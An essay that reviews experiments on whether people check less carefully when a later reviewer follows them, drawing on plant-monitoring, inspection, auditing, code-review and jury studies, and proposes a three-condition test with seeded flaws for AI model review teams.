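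It is much less clear than it was in 1993 that loafing is the normal result of working in a group. Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021), in *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*, combined 622 effect sizes with a total sample of 320,632 and found no overall effect of teamwork on effort. According to TU Dortmund's press release (2021), researchers had usually studied either losses or gains, and this was the first analysis to combine them. This matters because an average over experiments designed to produce loafing will naturally show loafing.

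The new average of about zero combines real losses with real gains, so it does not show that having a partner makes no difference. Torka and colleagues could partly predict whether effort would fall or rise from how dispensable people's contributions were, whether they could compare their performance with that of others, and whether anyone could evaluate it. The plant experiments without feedback were close to the worst case on all three, because one check was enough, the partition hid the partner's work, and only the team's score counted.

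There was no detectable difference between established teams and strangers brought together for the experiment, or between tasks that were meaningful and tasks that were not. The finding about meaningful tasks conflicts with the earlier meta-analysis, and it weakens the argument that people who choose to work on AI safety care too much about it to loaf.

Torka and colleagues also found that people who worked harder in a team reported it, but people who worked less hard did not. The questionnaire results in the 2016 plant experiment fit this pattern. The pattern is also a reason for caution about the more positive evidence that Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues review. They argue that psychologists came to see losses as nearly inevitable partly because they relied on laboratory experiments, and they describe field and vignette studies in which people often worked harder in groups than alone.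 In a vignette study, people read about a situation and say how they would act in it. If people don't notice or admit their own loafing, such studies will mostly find gains. The field studies don't have this weakness, and they are a reason not to assume that professionals will behave like students in a simulated plant.

### From the control room to reviews in stages

The plant experiments are still the best evidence that a redundant partner can make a checker less careful. But they differ from a review before release in three ways, some of which would make the effect stronger in such a review and others weaker.

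Competing work may affect how carefully people check. In the 2016 experiment by Cymek and colleagues, participants shared the monitoring but were solely responsible for the arithmetic and the coolant. Each report they let pass gave them a few more seconds for those other tasks. The paper did not include scores on them, so it isn't clear whether people with a partner worked less or just moved their effort to where it was needed more, which would have been fairly sensible. A red-teamer who is also preparing tests for the next model has the same choice, and either way the current model's transcripts go unread. Reviewers with only one task have less reason to skip anything, so an experiment in a quiet room could find no loss even if there is one in ordinary work.

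Scoring only the team probably made the loss larger than it would be in most companies, because a partner who did nothing could still share in a perfect score. Reviewers of AI models usually have their names on some of their work. But if a company never traces missed flaws to the people who missed them, its reviewers work in conditions closer to those of the Berlin experiments without feedback.

Timing is the hardest difference to allow for. In the simulation, both partners had the same five seconds to react to a report before it disappeared, so neither could go back over what the other had let pass. In a staged review, the material remains available, and the second checker may spend days on it with the first checker's report to hand. This difference doesn't matter in Cheng's free-rider model, but it matters a great deal if reviewers are careful mainly because they fear being found out.

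## Experiments in which one check follows another

The first checker gets no feedback from the second while working, and knows about the later check only from being told to expect it. Some of these experiments mainly provide evidence about second checkers, who can know far more about the first.

### Students checking transcripts

The earliest experiment is Conte and Jacobs (1997), *Redundant systems influences on performance*, which Bertović describes in some detail. Students checked transcripts that contained 12 planted errors. Some worked alone. Others believed that a fellow student, a faculty member, a computer, or a student and a faculty member together would also check the transcripts, either before or after them. Conte and Jacobs also varied whether anyone could identify a student's own work. They counted three kinds of mistake: overlooking an error, reporting an error that wasn't there,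 and entering a real error in the wrong category of the check sheet.

Students with a partner made more mistakes than students working alone. They made more mistakes when the partner seemed more reliable, and they loafed less when their own contributions could be identified.

The results are fairly clear for second checkers. By Cymek's account, people who took over a document from a highly reliable checker spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable checker did not. The effect on first checkers is much less clear, because neither Bertović nor Cymek reports their results separately. The general finding that partners made more mistakes combines both positions, so a large drop in accuracy among second checkers could produce it even if every first checker worked as carefully as someone alone.

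Conte and Jacobs concluded that a backup can "enhance or obscure accountability", depending on its status. Greater accountability made people more accurate and more willing to spend time on the task. These findings are compatible with a $\Delta$ of either sign. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the order of checks and the quality of the partner matter, but poor evidence on whether expecting a later check makes people careless.

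### Trainee inspectors and a nuclear waste canister

Bertović studied only the first checker's position. The participants were 29 men in non-destructive testing, which means looking for flaws in a component without cutting it open. Twenty-three were trainees and six were researchers. They inspected 20 ultrasonic images of a copper part from a canister for spent nuclear fuel, marked every defect above a set signal strength, and measured its size. The images contained 37 such defects, with zero to six in each image. The defects were real, but they served the same purpose as seeded flaws because the original inspector and a computer algorithm had already located them.

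Everyone did the task twice, once after reading that they were working alone and once after reading that they were in a team with a partner who would do the task after them and with whom they could not communicate. An experiment in which each person works under both conditions, in an order set by chance, is called a *crossover design*. It compares people with themselves, so differences in skill between inspectors matter little. Bertović balanced the order so that practice would not favour either condition.

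The participants thought that the study tested whether teams are more efficient than individuals, and that both quality and speed counted. In both conditions they identified themselves only by a code, so their superiors could not trace a miss to anyone.

The two instructions made no significant difference. Either way, the inspectors missed about one defect on average and raised no false alarms. They measured five defects wrongly when they believed they were alone, and six when they expected a partner.

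A catch rate of about 97% leaves little to compare. This ceiling effect usually raises the concern that scores can't improve much, but here it could also hide a decline, even though scores had plenty of room to fall. If most defects are so obvious that a half-attentive inspector finds them, attention can fall a long way before the catch rate does. Bertović did not analyse how long people searched, so the study would have missed a drop in effort that didn't affect the catch rate.

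Measuring the defects was harder than finding them, and did leave room for performance to drop. After Bertović excluded three defects that were barely distinguishable from the background noise, 34 remained. The inspectors measured roughly 85% of these correctly when alone and 82% when they expected a partner. This small drop was not statistically significant and may well be due to chance.

In the crossover design, people saw the same images in both rounds, in a different order, so anyone who remembered where a defect was could find it the second time without much care. Bertović also suspected that participants approached both rounds in the same way, since the work was identical apart from one sentence in the instructions.

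Bertović's second experiment tested second checkers. Fifty-five people, again mostly trainees, checked a report on the same 20 images, supposedly written by another inspector. Some were told only that they had a partner, and others that the partner had long experience of ultrasonic testing. The report contained 13 errors: three missing defects, eight wrong sizes and two false alarms. Participants who were told that their partner was experienced missed no more errors than the others did. The participants had apparently stopped believing that the partner was an expert, because only five of them rated the partner's work above their own.

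Bertović suggested that participants who received a faulty report had compensated for a weak colleague, since they ended up with fewer misses and false alarms than the report contained. But anyone who corrects one error and adds none will improve on a faulty report, even without extra effort. Only a comparison with people working alone could show compensation, which this experiment lacked.

Bertović meant to plant nine errors in the report, but a computer check after the experiment found 13. The extra errors came from faults in the reference data, which was supposed to be the answer key. Anyone who measures a catch rate with seeded flaws faces the same risk. Bertović advised running a full pilot first, even if that leaves fewer people for the main experiment.

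### Quality control in a simulated chemical works

Cymek and Manzey published two experiments in 2022 that come closer to the Berlin research on simultaneous monitoring. As Cymek summarises them, participants did three jobs at once in a simulated chemical production process. One was quality control, which they did alone, as the first of two checkers, or as the second. The second checker did not see the first checker's verdicts in one experiment, but in the other received verdicts from a highly reliable partner.

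Cymek and Manzey found that when the check was non-blinded, first checkers worked as hard as people working alone, but second checkers verified far fewer products. They had expected only the second checkers to loaf, because the first would know that a colleague could judge their work. When the check was blinded, neither checker put in less effort than people working alone, though Cymek and Manzey had expected both to.

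According to *Lean back or lean in?*, the second checkers verified less and less as they learned that their partner rarely made mistakes, and they missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone. Skipping a check also saved them a lot of work, because the partner reported only that a product was deficient, not which reading was off, so confirming the verdict meant going through all the readings again.

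The second checkers did not put more effort into the other two jobs, for which they alone were responsible, so a shift of effort to those jobs can't explain the drop. The 2016 plant experiment could not rule out such a shift. The first checkers had the same competing work and a similar reason to skip some checks, yet they skipped no more than people working alone. Competing work may make loafing worse, but it was not enough to cause it in people who checked first.

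Pairs caught more defects than individuals in both experiments, even where the second checker had eased off.

### Searching for letters in simulated mammograms

Cymek then ran two preregistered experiments without the competing work, with about 20 people in each group. Participants searched 320 images, designed to resemble mammograms, for the letter E hidden in grey noise. They had to ignore the letter F, which stood for a harmless structure that looks like a tumour. Only 32 images contained any targets, because targets are also rare in real screening. These images contained 36 targets in total, nine in each quarter of the session.

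The images appeared four at a time. A frame around them turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36, to encourage people to spend no more than about nine seconds on each image. They could take longer, but Cymek asked them to keep the pink frame to a minimum.

Each image was blurred except inside a small rectangle that moved with the mouse. People had to move the rectangle over a letter to find it, so the computer could record how much of the image they uncovered and how long they took. Someone making less effort might rush across the whole image, which would reduce the time taken, or carefully search only part of it, which would reduce the area uncovered. Both measures can also be used on the 288 images with nothing to find, where there is no catch rate to calculate.

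No participant had a real partner. Cymek simulated one with partitions and a sham network login, as in the 2016 plant experiment. A connection icon flashed from time to time under the first checker's folder of finished images, as if the folder were being sent to the next desk. Second checkers waited about eight minutes for their first folder to appear. Cymek later combined the records of first and second checkers to calculate what each pair would have found.

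In the blinded experiment, Cymek told first checkers that they would search first in a two-person team, that their partner would not see their results, and that only the team's combined performance would count. According to most of the theories, these conditions are close to ideal for loafing. In the non-blinded experiment, first checkers learned that their partner would receive their marks.

| | Sole checkers | First checkers | Second checkers |
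|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded: targets found out of nine | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 |
| Blinded: share of image uncovered | 88.6% | 89.5% | 87.5% |
| Non-blinded: targets found out of nine | 3.51 | 4.36 | n/a |
| Non-blinded: the same, last quarter only | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 |
| Non-blinded: share of image uncovered | 88.7% | 91.3% | 87.3% |
| Non-blinded: seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 |
| Non-blinded: false alarms in the session | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 |

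#### The first checkers

First checkers found more targets than sole checkers in both experiments, which is the opposite of the effect expected from loafing. In the blinded experiment, first checkers caught about 50% of the targets and sole checkers caught about 40%, so the estimate of $\Delta$ was roughly +10 percentage points. In the non-blinded experiment, it was about +9 points. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.141 for all three blinded groups together, and p = 0.143 for the non-blinded first and sole checkers).

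Cymek gives no confidence intervals for these differences, but they can be calculated from the published averages and test statistics. The 95% interval for $\Delta$ runs from about 0 to +20 points in the blinded experiment and from about −3 to +22 in the non-blinded one. The groups were too small to reliably detect any but large differences, yet the results are still hard to reconcile with a ten-point loss on this task. Pooling the two experiments gives a gain of about 10 points, with an interval from 2 to 17. However, pooling treats blinded and non-blinded checks as equivalent, and nobody planned the comparison in advance, so the result is a reason to look for gains but doesn't prove that there is one.

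In the non-blinded experiment, first checkers whose marks would go to a partner spent 17% longer on each image than sole checkers. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.072, which the paper's discussion misprints as 0.72). To explain this, Cymek suggests that expecting to be evaluated may both prevent loafing and make people work harder than they would alone.

The search times fit that idea, but the catch rates don't fit it very well. If first checkers found more because a colleague would see their marks, the gain should have been bigger when the colleague was going to see them. It was nearly the same, at 0.89 targets out of nine in the blinded experiment and 0.85 in the non-blinded one. The non-blinded first checkers also raised more than twice as many false alarms as the sole checkers. That difference was not significant either (p = 0.221), but they may have made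 some of their extra catches because they were more willing to mark doubtful spots.

In the blinded experiment, first checkers found more targets without uncovering noticeably more of the images or taking noticeably longer. The groups were made up of different people, so the first checkers may just have been better at the task. Or they may have looked more attentively in a way that mouse movements don't show.

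Attention can change even when mouse movements don't. In the experiment for *Lean back or lean in?*, 42 students searched circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot that had supposedly inspected them. Both groups uncovered about as much of the boards with the mouse, in about the same time. But of five defects that the robot had left unmarked, students who followed the robot found 3.30 on average, while students working alone found 4.23.

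Equal search times are therefore weak evidence that the checkers were equally careful. Catch rates test this more directly, and the first checkers' catch rates were no lower.

#### The second checkers

In the blinded experiment, second checkers did about as well as sole checkers. In the non-blinded one, they saw marks that Cymek had prepared, which resembled the work of an excellent colleague who suddenly became tired. Every target was correctly marked in the first 240 images and none in the last 80.

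The second checkers searched for significantly less time than the first checkers (p = 0.007). But this comparison exaggerates any loafing, because the first checkers searched for longer than sole checkers did. The second checkers were only slightly quicker than the sole checkers, and in the last quarter they found almost as many of the unmarked targets. Neither difference was significant. However, they were less willing to add marks of their own, and raised about a quarter as many false alarms as the sole checkers (p = 0.015).

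The second checkers may have been partly aware that they were making less effort. They averaged 5.18 on a seven-point scale when asked whether they had put in as much effort as they would have alone, while first checkers averaged 6.12 (p = 0.051). Cymek thinks the second checkers may have adopted a "quick-check mentality". That would be a deliberate strategy, and so perhaps easier to correct than a loss of motivation that people don't notice.

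The competing work may help explain the much larger drop in 2022, as Cymek suggests. The marks could also have made a difference. In the letter search, a mark showed exactly where the supposed target was, so confirming it took a moment and left time for the rest of the image. In the chemical task, confirming a verdict took as long as the original check. But the experiments differed in several ways at once, so their results don't show which differences mattered.

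#### The pairs

Blinded pairs found 71% of the targets. Cymek's benchmark was about 64%, which is what two independent checkers with the sole checkers' catch rate would have found. The pairs beat it because their members had higher individual catch rates than the sole checkers. From those higher rates, the formula for independent checkers predicts about 73%. The small shortfall is what one would expect if some letters were harder for everyone to see.

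In the last quarter of the session, pairs found 70% of the targets in the blinded experiment and 67% in the non-blinded one. Cymek concluded that it made little difference to the team whether the second checker saw the first one's results. That conclusion needs some care, because the second checkers in the non-blinded experiment had seen the marks of an invented expert, not those of the people with whom Cymek later paired them. A real first checker found fewer than half the targets. The experiment can't show whether a second checker who received such patchy marks would trust them too much and miss a lot, or notice the gaps and search harder.

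### Why the first checkers may have shown no loss

Five of these experiments (Bertović's first, the two from 2022 and the two with letters) compared first checkers, separately from second checkers, with people working alone. First checkers were not significantly less careful in any of the five. The clear declines in care occurred among second checkers who could see the work of a reliable predecessor.

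All five come from one academic circle. Manzey co-wrote the 2022 experiments and examined Bertović's dissertation at the university in Berlin where Cymek works. An independent replication would therefore be very valuable. But the researchers are unlikely to have hoped for these results, since Bertović predicted loafing among first checkers, and Cymek did too for the blinded search.

A ceiling effect is a good explanation for Bertović's result but a poor one for Cymek's, where sole checkers missed six targets in ten. However, Cymek notes that people loaf less on difficult tasks because they don't feel that they are merely duplicating someone else's contribution. Since an easy task can hide loafing and a hard one can prevent it, the effect would be most likely to appear with moderately difficult flaws, which neither researcher used.

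Novelty could also have kept people careful. Bertović points out that the trainees had never evaluated this kind of data and may have welcomed the chance to learn. Cymek's participants searched for letters in noise for about an hour and had little time to get bored. Still, in the blinded experiment, their average time per image fell from 8.80 seconds in the first quarter to 6.91 in the last, at about the same rate for first checkers as for sole checkers. In the simultaneous plant experiment of 2016, however, people with a partner had diverged from the others within 48 minutes. So there is no sign that first and sole checkers were about to diverge in the letter search, though an hour is very short compared with the time people spend in a job.

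The coloured frame may have hidden a difference in search time between the groups. It gave everyone the same visible deadline, and people who pace themselves by a deadline may search at the same speed whatever they believe about a partner. The frame is less likely to have hidden a difference in catch rates, because two people can spend nine seconds on an image with very different degrees of attention.

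A more serious worry is that being observed can make participants in every group check carefully, leaving little difference between the groups. People in a laboratory assume that someone will analyse what they do, and *Lean back or lean in?* lists this among the reasons why loafing is hard to detect there. Bertović describes an earlier study in which experienced inspectors spent hours on an area that they would normally have finished in far less time, because they were afraid that their superiors would judge them. Once they had been promised anonymity, they worked at about their usual pace.

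But second checkers also knew they were in a laboratory, and in 2022 they still cut back sharply on checking. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who monitored a system at the same time as a partner did too. Being observed evidently does not suppress loafing altogether, but these experiments cannot rule out that it suppresses a weaker tendency to loaf in first checkers.

The first checkers may have forgotten about their partner. They had an instruction, a heading that read "first inspection" and an icon that flashed now and then, whereas a non-blinded second checker saw a colleague's marks all the time. The 2016 experiment makes this explanation less convincing, because its participants couldn't see their partner either and still checked less. However, that experiment differed in timing and in much else about the task. None of these experiments directly tested the effect of timing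 by giving the same material to people who believe that a partner is checking it now and to people who believe that a partner will check it later.

The last explanation is that first checkers had little reason to assume that a stranger doing a difficult task for the first time would catch what they missed. In the blinded letter search, Cymek told them nothing about how reliable their partner was, and they never saw a result from the second check. Second checkers in the 2022 experiment, by contrast, eased off gradually as they saw, one product after another, that their partner was nearly always right.

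Nobody in these experiments had more than two hours to learn how good the later check was. Reviewers who have worked with the same later stage for months have seen which of their misses it caught, or at least heard that nothing got past it. If first checkers learn to rely on a good colleague, as second checkers do, their checking would get worse only after they had time to learn, so experiments this short could miss the effect.

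## Evidence from professionals and working review systems

Most of the volunteers in the laboratory experiments were students or trainees who spent an hour or two on an unfamiliar task and had little at stake. Professional reviewers know the later stages of their review process better and have more to lose from a missed error. The evidence about them comes from auditing, industry, breast screening, software and the courts, but very little of it measures what a test with seeded flaws would measure. This section starts with auditing because an auditor can know in advance that a regulator may inspect the file.

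### Auditors who expect an inspection

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a selection of audits after the auditors sign them. Lead audit partners must also hand each listed client to a colleague after five years, who can then read the previous partner's working papers. Both are later checks of a kind, and Winn (2014), in *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, tested how they affect an auditor's plans.

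The participants were 98 professional auditors from three firms, nearly two-thirds of them partners. Each played a partner who had two current clients and would take over a third later. The partner had spent 1,440 hours on the larger current client the year before. Participants decided how many hours to spend on it this year, within a limit on total hours for all three clients. Winn told some participants that their firm rated the risk of a PCAOB inspection of this client as high, and told others that the firm rated it as low. Some also learned that this was their last year with the client.

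The table gives the average change in planned hours for the 85 people whose answers Winn analysed. Winn had dropped seven who failed a comprehension check and six with extreme answers.

| | Low inspection risk | High inspection risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the client | −28 | +41 |
| Last year with the client | −62 | −7 |

A high inspection risk added about 61 hours on average, or 4% of the previous year's total. Being in the last year with the client reduced hours by about 39. Both effects were statistically significant, though they were weaker when Winn included the people previously excluded.

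Auditors in their last year before rotation spent 93 hours preparing for their future client, compared with 56 for the others. That difference accounts for nearly all of the 39-hour drop before rotation, so the drop doesn't show that auditors were leaving work to their successors. The successor's review may have made them more careful, as supporters of rotation expect, while the demands of the new client had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Winn's design can't separate the two effects.

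The auditors did not predict this result. When Winn asked them what outgoing partners do in real audits, they answered, on average, that these partners work slightly harder than before. Asking professionals whether a later check affects them evidently works no better than asking the students in the Berlin plant simulation.

The inspection result is cleaner, but it concerns planned hours, and more hours don't necessarily mean more errors found. Winn asked participants how they would divide their time among eight activities, and only documentation gained significantly more hours when the inspection risk was high. That would be sensible given what inspectors look for. Bhaskar, in *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?*, cites research in which about 84% of the deficiencies inspectors reported were unrelated to a misstatement in the accounts. Many were failures to document the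 work properly. A red-teamer who expects outsiders to read the final report may likewise put the extra effort into writing it up and find no more flaws in the transcripts.

Bhaskar's own experiment varied whether there were inspections. The participants were 105 undergraduates, not auditors, and the instructions avoided auditing terms. In each of 20 rounds, a student verified the value of two assets. One had a 40% chance of being bad, meaning worth less than its seller claimed, and the other had a 20% chance. Students chose an effort level from 1 to 5 for each asset, with a combined limit of 6. More effort cost more play money but raised the chance of detecting a bad asset. Students who certified a bad asset as good had a 50% chance of being caught, which cost them 6,000 units.

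About half the students also faced a review board. It inspected their work in half of the rounds, and 95% of its inspections were of the riskier asset. An inspection cost 150 units, plus a penalty of up to 150 for low effort. Bhaskar set the amounts so that an effort level of 3 earned the most money for both assets, with or without inspections. Any change in effort therefore had to have a cause other than money. Embarrassment is one possible cause, since the students knew that the experimenter would read out everyone's penalties to the group at the end.

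Among the 96 students in the analysis, inspections raised average effort on the riskier asset from 2.54 to 3.38. Effort on the safer asset barely changed (2.40 without inspections and 2.27 with them). But students in the group with inspections more often certified the safer asset as good after their own check indicated that it was bad. They did so after 15% of these warnings, compared with 7% in the group without inspections. The warnings were right 90% of the time.

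The evidence for that second effect is weaker (p = 0.064), although a preliminary study with 44 people found a larger difference, 19% versus 2%. Bhaskar thinks anxiety about the inspected asset drew attention away from the other one. A further study with a looser limit on total effort suggests this happens mainly when people are short of resources. Reviewers are usually short of time before a model release, so a company that announces an audit of its cybersecurity tests might get better cybersecurity tests and worse work on everything else.

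### Checks that judge and checks that back up

A PCAOB inspector examines an audit after the report is out, mainly to check whether the auditor followed the standards. By then, any error the auditor missed has already reached investors, so the inspection judges the auditor but does little to limit the damage. A colleague who reads the same material a week later, fixes any errors and tells nobody provides a back-up without judging the reviewer.

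The example of the brief with nine financial figures shows why this difference could decide the sign of $\Delta$. Let $H$ be what an escaped error costs the reviewer (600 minutes in that example) and $X$ the cost of being shown to have missed it. A later stage repairs a share $r$ of the reviewer's misses in time and traces a share $s$ of them back to the reviewer. The average cost of a miss is then

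$$(1 - r)H + sX.$$

A sole checker whose misses nobody traces bears the full $H$, so adding a later check gives that checker a reason to put in more effort only if $sX$ is greater than $rH$. Effort can only go up if the later check only judges the first checker's work, because $r is then zero, and can only go down if it only backs up that work, because $s$ is then zero.

The earlier threshold of 600 minutes assumed that the reviewer was told about every miss the later stage caught, so that $s$ equalled $r$. If the company compares the two sets of findings for only one caught miss in ten, being found out has to be as bad for the reviewer as losing more than 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours, before the later check raises effort. Few companies that add a second reviewer also set up a routine for telling the first one what they missed, so many later checks are probably closer to pure back-ups than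 their designers think.

The auditors' response to inspections fits this account. The blinded letter search fits it badly, because the first checkers did no worse than sole checkers even though nobody was going to trace the first checkers' misses. Perhaps their own estimate of $r$ was near zero, or they weren't weighing trade-offs at all.

The auditors' results are also a poor guide to how strongly AI reviewers would react, because auditors face unusually large penalties. According to Bhaskar, the PCAOB can fine an individual up to $100,000 for unintentional negligence and ban them from auditing public companies. Former employees of one of the four largest firms told Winn or Winn's sources that partners there personally pay $50,000 for each serious deficiency. Red-teamers are not fined for a transcript that METR later finds troubling. Winn's auditors also weren't sole checkers, since a second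 partner in the same firm reviews every audit. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding a check with penalties to the checks already in place.

The outside reviews of AI models partly judge earlier work and partly serve as a back-up check. Transluce's study of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations mostly judges work by OpenAI's staff. METR's search through a training run for misbehaviour that the company's monitors missed is more of a back-up, though finding any would also reflect badly on whoever built the monitors.

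### Two readers in industry and breast screening

Many industries rely on two-person checks, but there is little evidence that these catch more errors. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, searched six databases for quantitative studies outside healthcare and found nine. Two were about aviation, three were about chemical manufacturing, and four were psychological studies of proofreading and visual search. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of the nine studies.

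Nine studies found no advantage from double checking, but copying, shared blind spots or small samples could explain this as well as people easing off could. The results also conflict with the 2022 quality control experiments, in which pairs did better than individuals. The review left out healthcare, so it has no bearing on two nurses checking a drug dose, probably the best-known double check.

In breast screening, two radiologists may read the same mammogram. Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) compared blinded with non-blinded reading in the Netherlands. Such a comparison can show whether hiding the first reader's verdict from the second helps the pair find more cancers, but not whether first readers check less carefully when they expect a second reading, because they expect one in both arrangements. Testing that would require some radiologists to believe that nobody else would read their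 images.

The total number of cancers found also doesn't show whether the first reader checked less carefully. Suppose a radiologist working alone catches 70% of cancers and a pair catches 82%. The first reader may have dropped to 40% while the second, working independently, still caught 70%, since $1 - 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.82$. Or the first reader may still have caught 70% while the second, influenced by the first reader's verdict, caught only 40% of the cancers the first missed, since $1 - 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.82$.

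Recording each reader's verdict separately would show which of these had happened, but a comparison with sole readers would still be unreliable, because nobody knows how many cancers there were to find. Suppose there are 100 cancers, and a first reader catches 70 of them whether or not a colleague follows. If nobody follows, and half of the 30 missed cancers are later found through symptoms, the hospital knows of 85 cancers and the reader seems to have caught 82% of them. If an equally good colleague follows, that colleague finds 21 of the 30, and symptoms reveal half of the remaining nine. The hospital then knows of about 95 cancers, and the first reader seems to have caught only 73%.

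The reader is as careful as before, but announcing a second reading appears to have lowered the detection rate by nine percentage points. An AI company would have the same problem if it compared its red-teamers' record on models that outsiders also examined with their record on models that nobody else examined. Seeded flaws avoid this problem.

### Naming a code reviewer at Meta

Software companies can run large experiments on real review work because their tools already assign reviewers and log what they do. At Meta, programmers can ask either a particular colleague or a whole team to review a change, and one person's approval is enough. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) suspected that requests to a team suffered from the *bystander effect*, in which people are less likely to act when others could.

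They tested this in the spring of 2023 with 12,500 programmers, randomly divided into two equal groups. For one group, whenever a change had only a team assigned to it, the software also assigned one person, picked at random from the three it ranked most suitable. The time changes spent waiting for review or under review fell by 11.6%.

An earlier trial by the same researchers makes it less likely that the gain came from sending each change to someone who knew the code. In that trial, a better method of suggesting reviewers raised the share of changes reviewed by one of its top three suggestions from 59% to 73%, but review time did not change significantly. Having a name on the request probably mattered, even though the rest of the team could still review the change.

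One engineer objected that the named reviewers would neglect their other reviews. Rigby and colleagues looked at changes that already had an individual reviewer and found no significant slowdown. The engineer's worry was the opposite of the concern that a back-up makes people idle, and it resembled Bhaskar's finding that attention to one task can come at the expense of another.

Meta's researchers did not count the bugs that reviewers caught or missed, so their measurements don't establish whether reviewers checked less carefully. They did track how long reviewers had each change open on screen, in order to detect anyone approving code without reading it, and found no significant difference (p = 0.37). But people can look for equally long and notice less, as the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot did.

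The trial also concerns an earlier stage of the work, when a team member who sees a request can leave it for somebody else. A first checker in a staged review already has the material and must file a report under their own name, so the temptation is to read it less closely rather than leave it unread. Naming a person gets the review started sooner but may or may not improve it.

The trial's strength is its realism. The engineers were doing their ordinary jobs and could not tell which version of the software they had, so they had no reason to behave well for an experimenter. None of the laboratory experiments on first checkers had this advantage. If Meta had planted known bugs in some of the changes, it could have measured almost directly how carefully the engineers checked.

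### Telling jurors about an appeal

Courts have long argued about what happens when people making a grave decision hear that someone else will review it. The best-known case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985). Bobby Caldwell had shot and killed a shopkeeper during a robbery, and his lawyers told the jury that his life was in its hands. The prosecutor called this unfair and told the jurors, "Your job is reviewable," because the state's supreme court would review their decision automatically. The trial judge agreed in front of them. The jurors sentenced Caldwell to death, and the Mississippi Supreme Court split four to four, which left the sentence in place.

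The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the death sentence, holding that such a sentence cannot rest on the decision of jurors who were led to believe that the responsibility lay elsewhere. Part of its reasoning was that the later check differed from what the jurors would have imagined. An appeal court works from a written record and usually presumes that the jury was right. In Mississippi, it could not show mercy at all, so if jurors left that question to the appeal judges, nobody would decide it.

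The Court also noted that the higher court would review only a death sentence, so a juror who wanted someone else to take the decision could get that only by voting for death. Release decisions can have a similar bias. If "no serious concerns" sends a model on to outside evaluators, while "stop" leaves the red-teamer to defend the delay alone, the red-teamer can hand off responsibility more easily by approving the model. Reviewers might then read every transcript carefully but report fewer flaws because they leave out the doubtful ones. Both their catch rate and their false alarms would fall, whereas inattention alone gives no particular reason for false alarms to fall.

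This is legal reasoning, and the Court did not establish that the prosecutor's remarks changed the outcome. It set aside the death sentence because it could not say that the remarks had no effect. Justice O'Connor, who agreed with the result, objected to the remarks because they were misleading, but thought jurors could hear accurate information about later review. According to Hoffmann in the *Indiana Law Journal*, the Court was reluctant in later cases to overturn death sentences on this ground.

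Research on real jurors gives the Court's worry some support. *The Capital Jury Project*, an early report from a study of people who had served in death penalty cases, found that many were unwilling to accept primary responsibility for the punishment. In states where a judge could override the jury's choice, jurors felt less responsible than jurors whose decision was binding. Some were relieved that someone else would decide, Monitor on Psychology (2011) reported. But jurors were not randomly assigned to states, and those who felt less responsible may still have weighed the evidence just as carefully. The psychological case depends on a link between responsibility and care, which Sherman, in the same law journal, lists as an assumption.

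Mock juries could test that link, since an experimenter can tell some jurors about an appeal and say nothing to others. Platania and Moran (1999), in *Due Process and the Death Penalty*, and Kaplan and Krupa (1986), in *Severe Penalties Under the Control of Others Can Reduce Guilt Verdicts*, ran similar experiments, but neither quite made that comparison. Platania and Moran showed 320 people a video based on a real sentencing hearing. Those who heard improper statements from the prosecutor recommended death more often than those who didn't, but this comparison can't isolate the effect of a promised review.

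Kaplan and Krupa asked 215 students to judge someone accused of cheating in an exam. Some would choose the punishment themselves, and others were told that an authority would choose it. Kaplan and Krupa found that guilty verdicts can become rarer when the authority has severe penalties to choose from. If leaving the punishment to someone else simply made people careless about convicting, guilty verdicts should have become more common. The students may have been reluctant to convict when they couldn't keep the punishment mild. However, the authority would only have set the penalty and would not have caught a wrong verdict.

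## How to design the test for an AI review team

Neither mock-jury experiment compared people who expected their verdict to be reviewed with people who knew it was final. An AI company can make the equivalent comparison with its own reviewers, because it decides what they read and who checks the same material afterwards.

In a workable protocol, each reviewer gets three *review packages* over three weeks. A package holds about 60 items, each small enough to check by itself. An item is a transcript with the automated grader's verdict, a table of scores with its log, or a safety claim with the tests cited for it. Most items come from the company's own recent tests, preferably from material of which it would otherwise review only a sample, and no two reviewers get the same ones. A few items contain seeded flaws, and these items are the same for every reviewer.

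Giving each reviewer separate real material lets the experimenters honestly say that nobody else will check it. The statement is true of everything except the planted items, which the experimenters remove afterwards. Identical packages would be simpler, but the statement would be false if twenty reviewers read copies of the same one.

### Three conditions

The obvious design has two conditions, one with a later check and one without. Its result would be hard to interpret, because a later check can both repair a miss and expose the person responsible for it. The protocol separates these effects with three conditions:

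- In the sole-checker condition, no colleague checks the package afterwards.
- In the blinded condition, a colleague checks the whole package without seeing the reviewer's findings, and nobody tells the reviewer what they missed.
- In the judged condition, a colleague checks the whole package, then reads the reviewer's report and lists what it missed.

A test with only the sole-checker and judged conditions could hide the effect of later checks, because being judged can cancel it. In the earlier example, a sole checker loses 600 minutes for each miss. A back-up that catches 70% of misses reduces the average loss to 180 minutes, which removes 70% of the checker's reason to be careful. If the checker also loses 600 minutes when shown to have missed something, the average loss in the judged condition returns to 600 minutes, which restores that reason. The test would then show no difference between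 the two conditions, and the company might wrongly conclude that later checks don't affect its reviewers.

With three conditions, the experimenters can estimate two differences in catch rate:

$$\Delta_{\text{backup}} = C_{\text{blinded}} - C_{\text{sole}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{judging}} = C_{\text{judged}} - C_{\text{blinded}}.$$

Suppose the catch rates are 60% for sole checkers, 52% in the blinded condition and 61% in the judged condition. Having a back-up lowers the catch rate by eight points, and being judged raises it by nine. A company with these results should keep its later stage and start telling reviewers what they missed.

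The colleague in the judged condition has to finish their own check before opening the report. Otherwise the colleague may copy from it, and reviewers who expect copying will see the later check as a weaker back-up than in the blinded condition. The two conditions would then differ in more than the judging.

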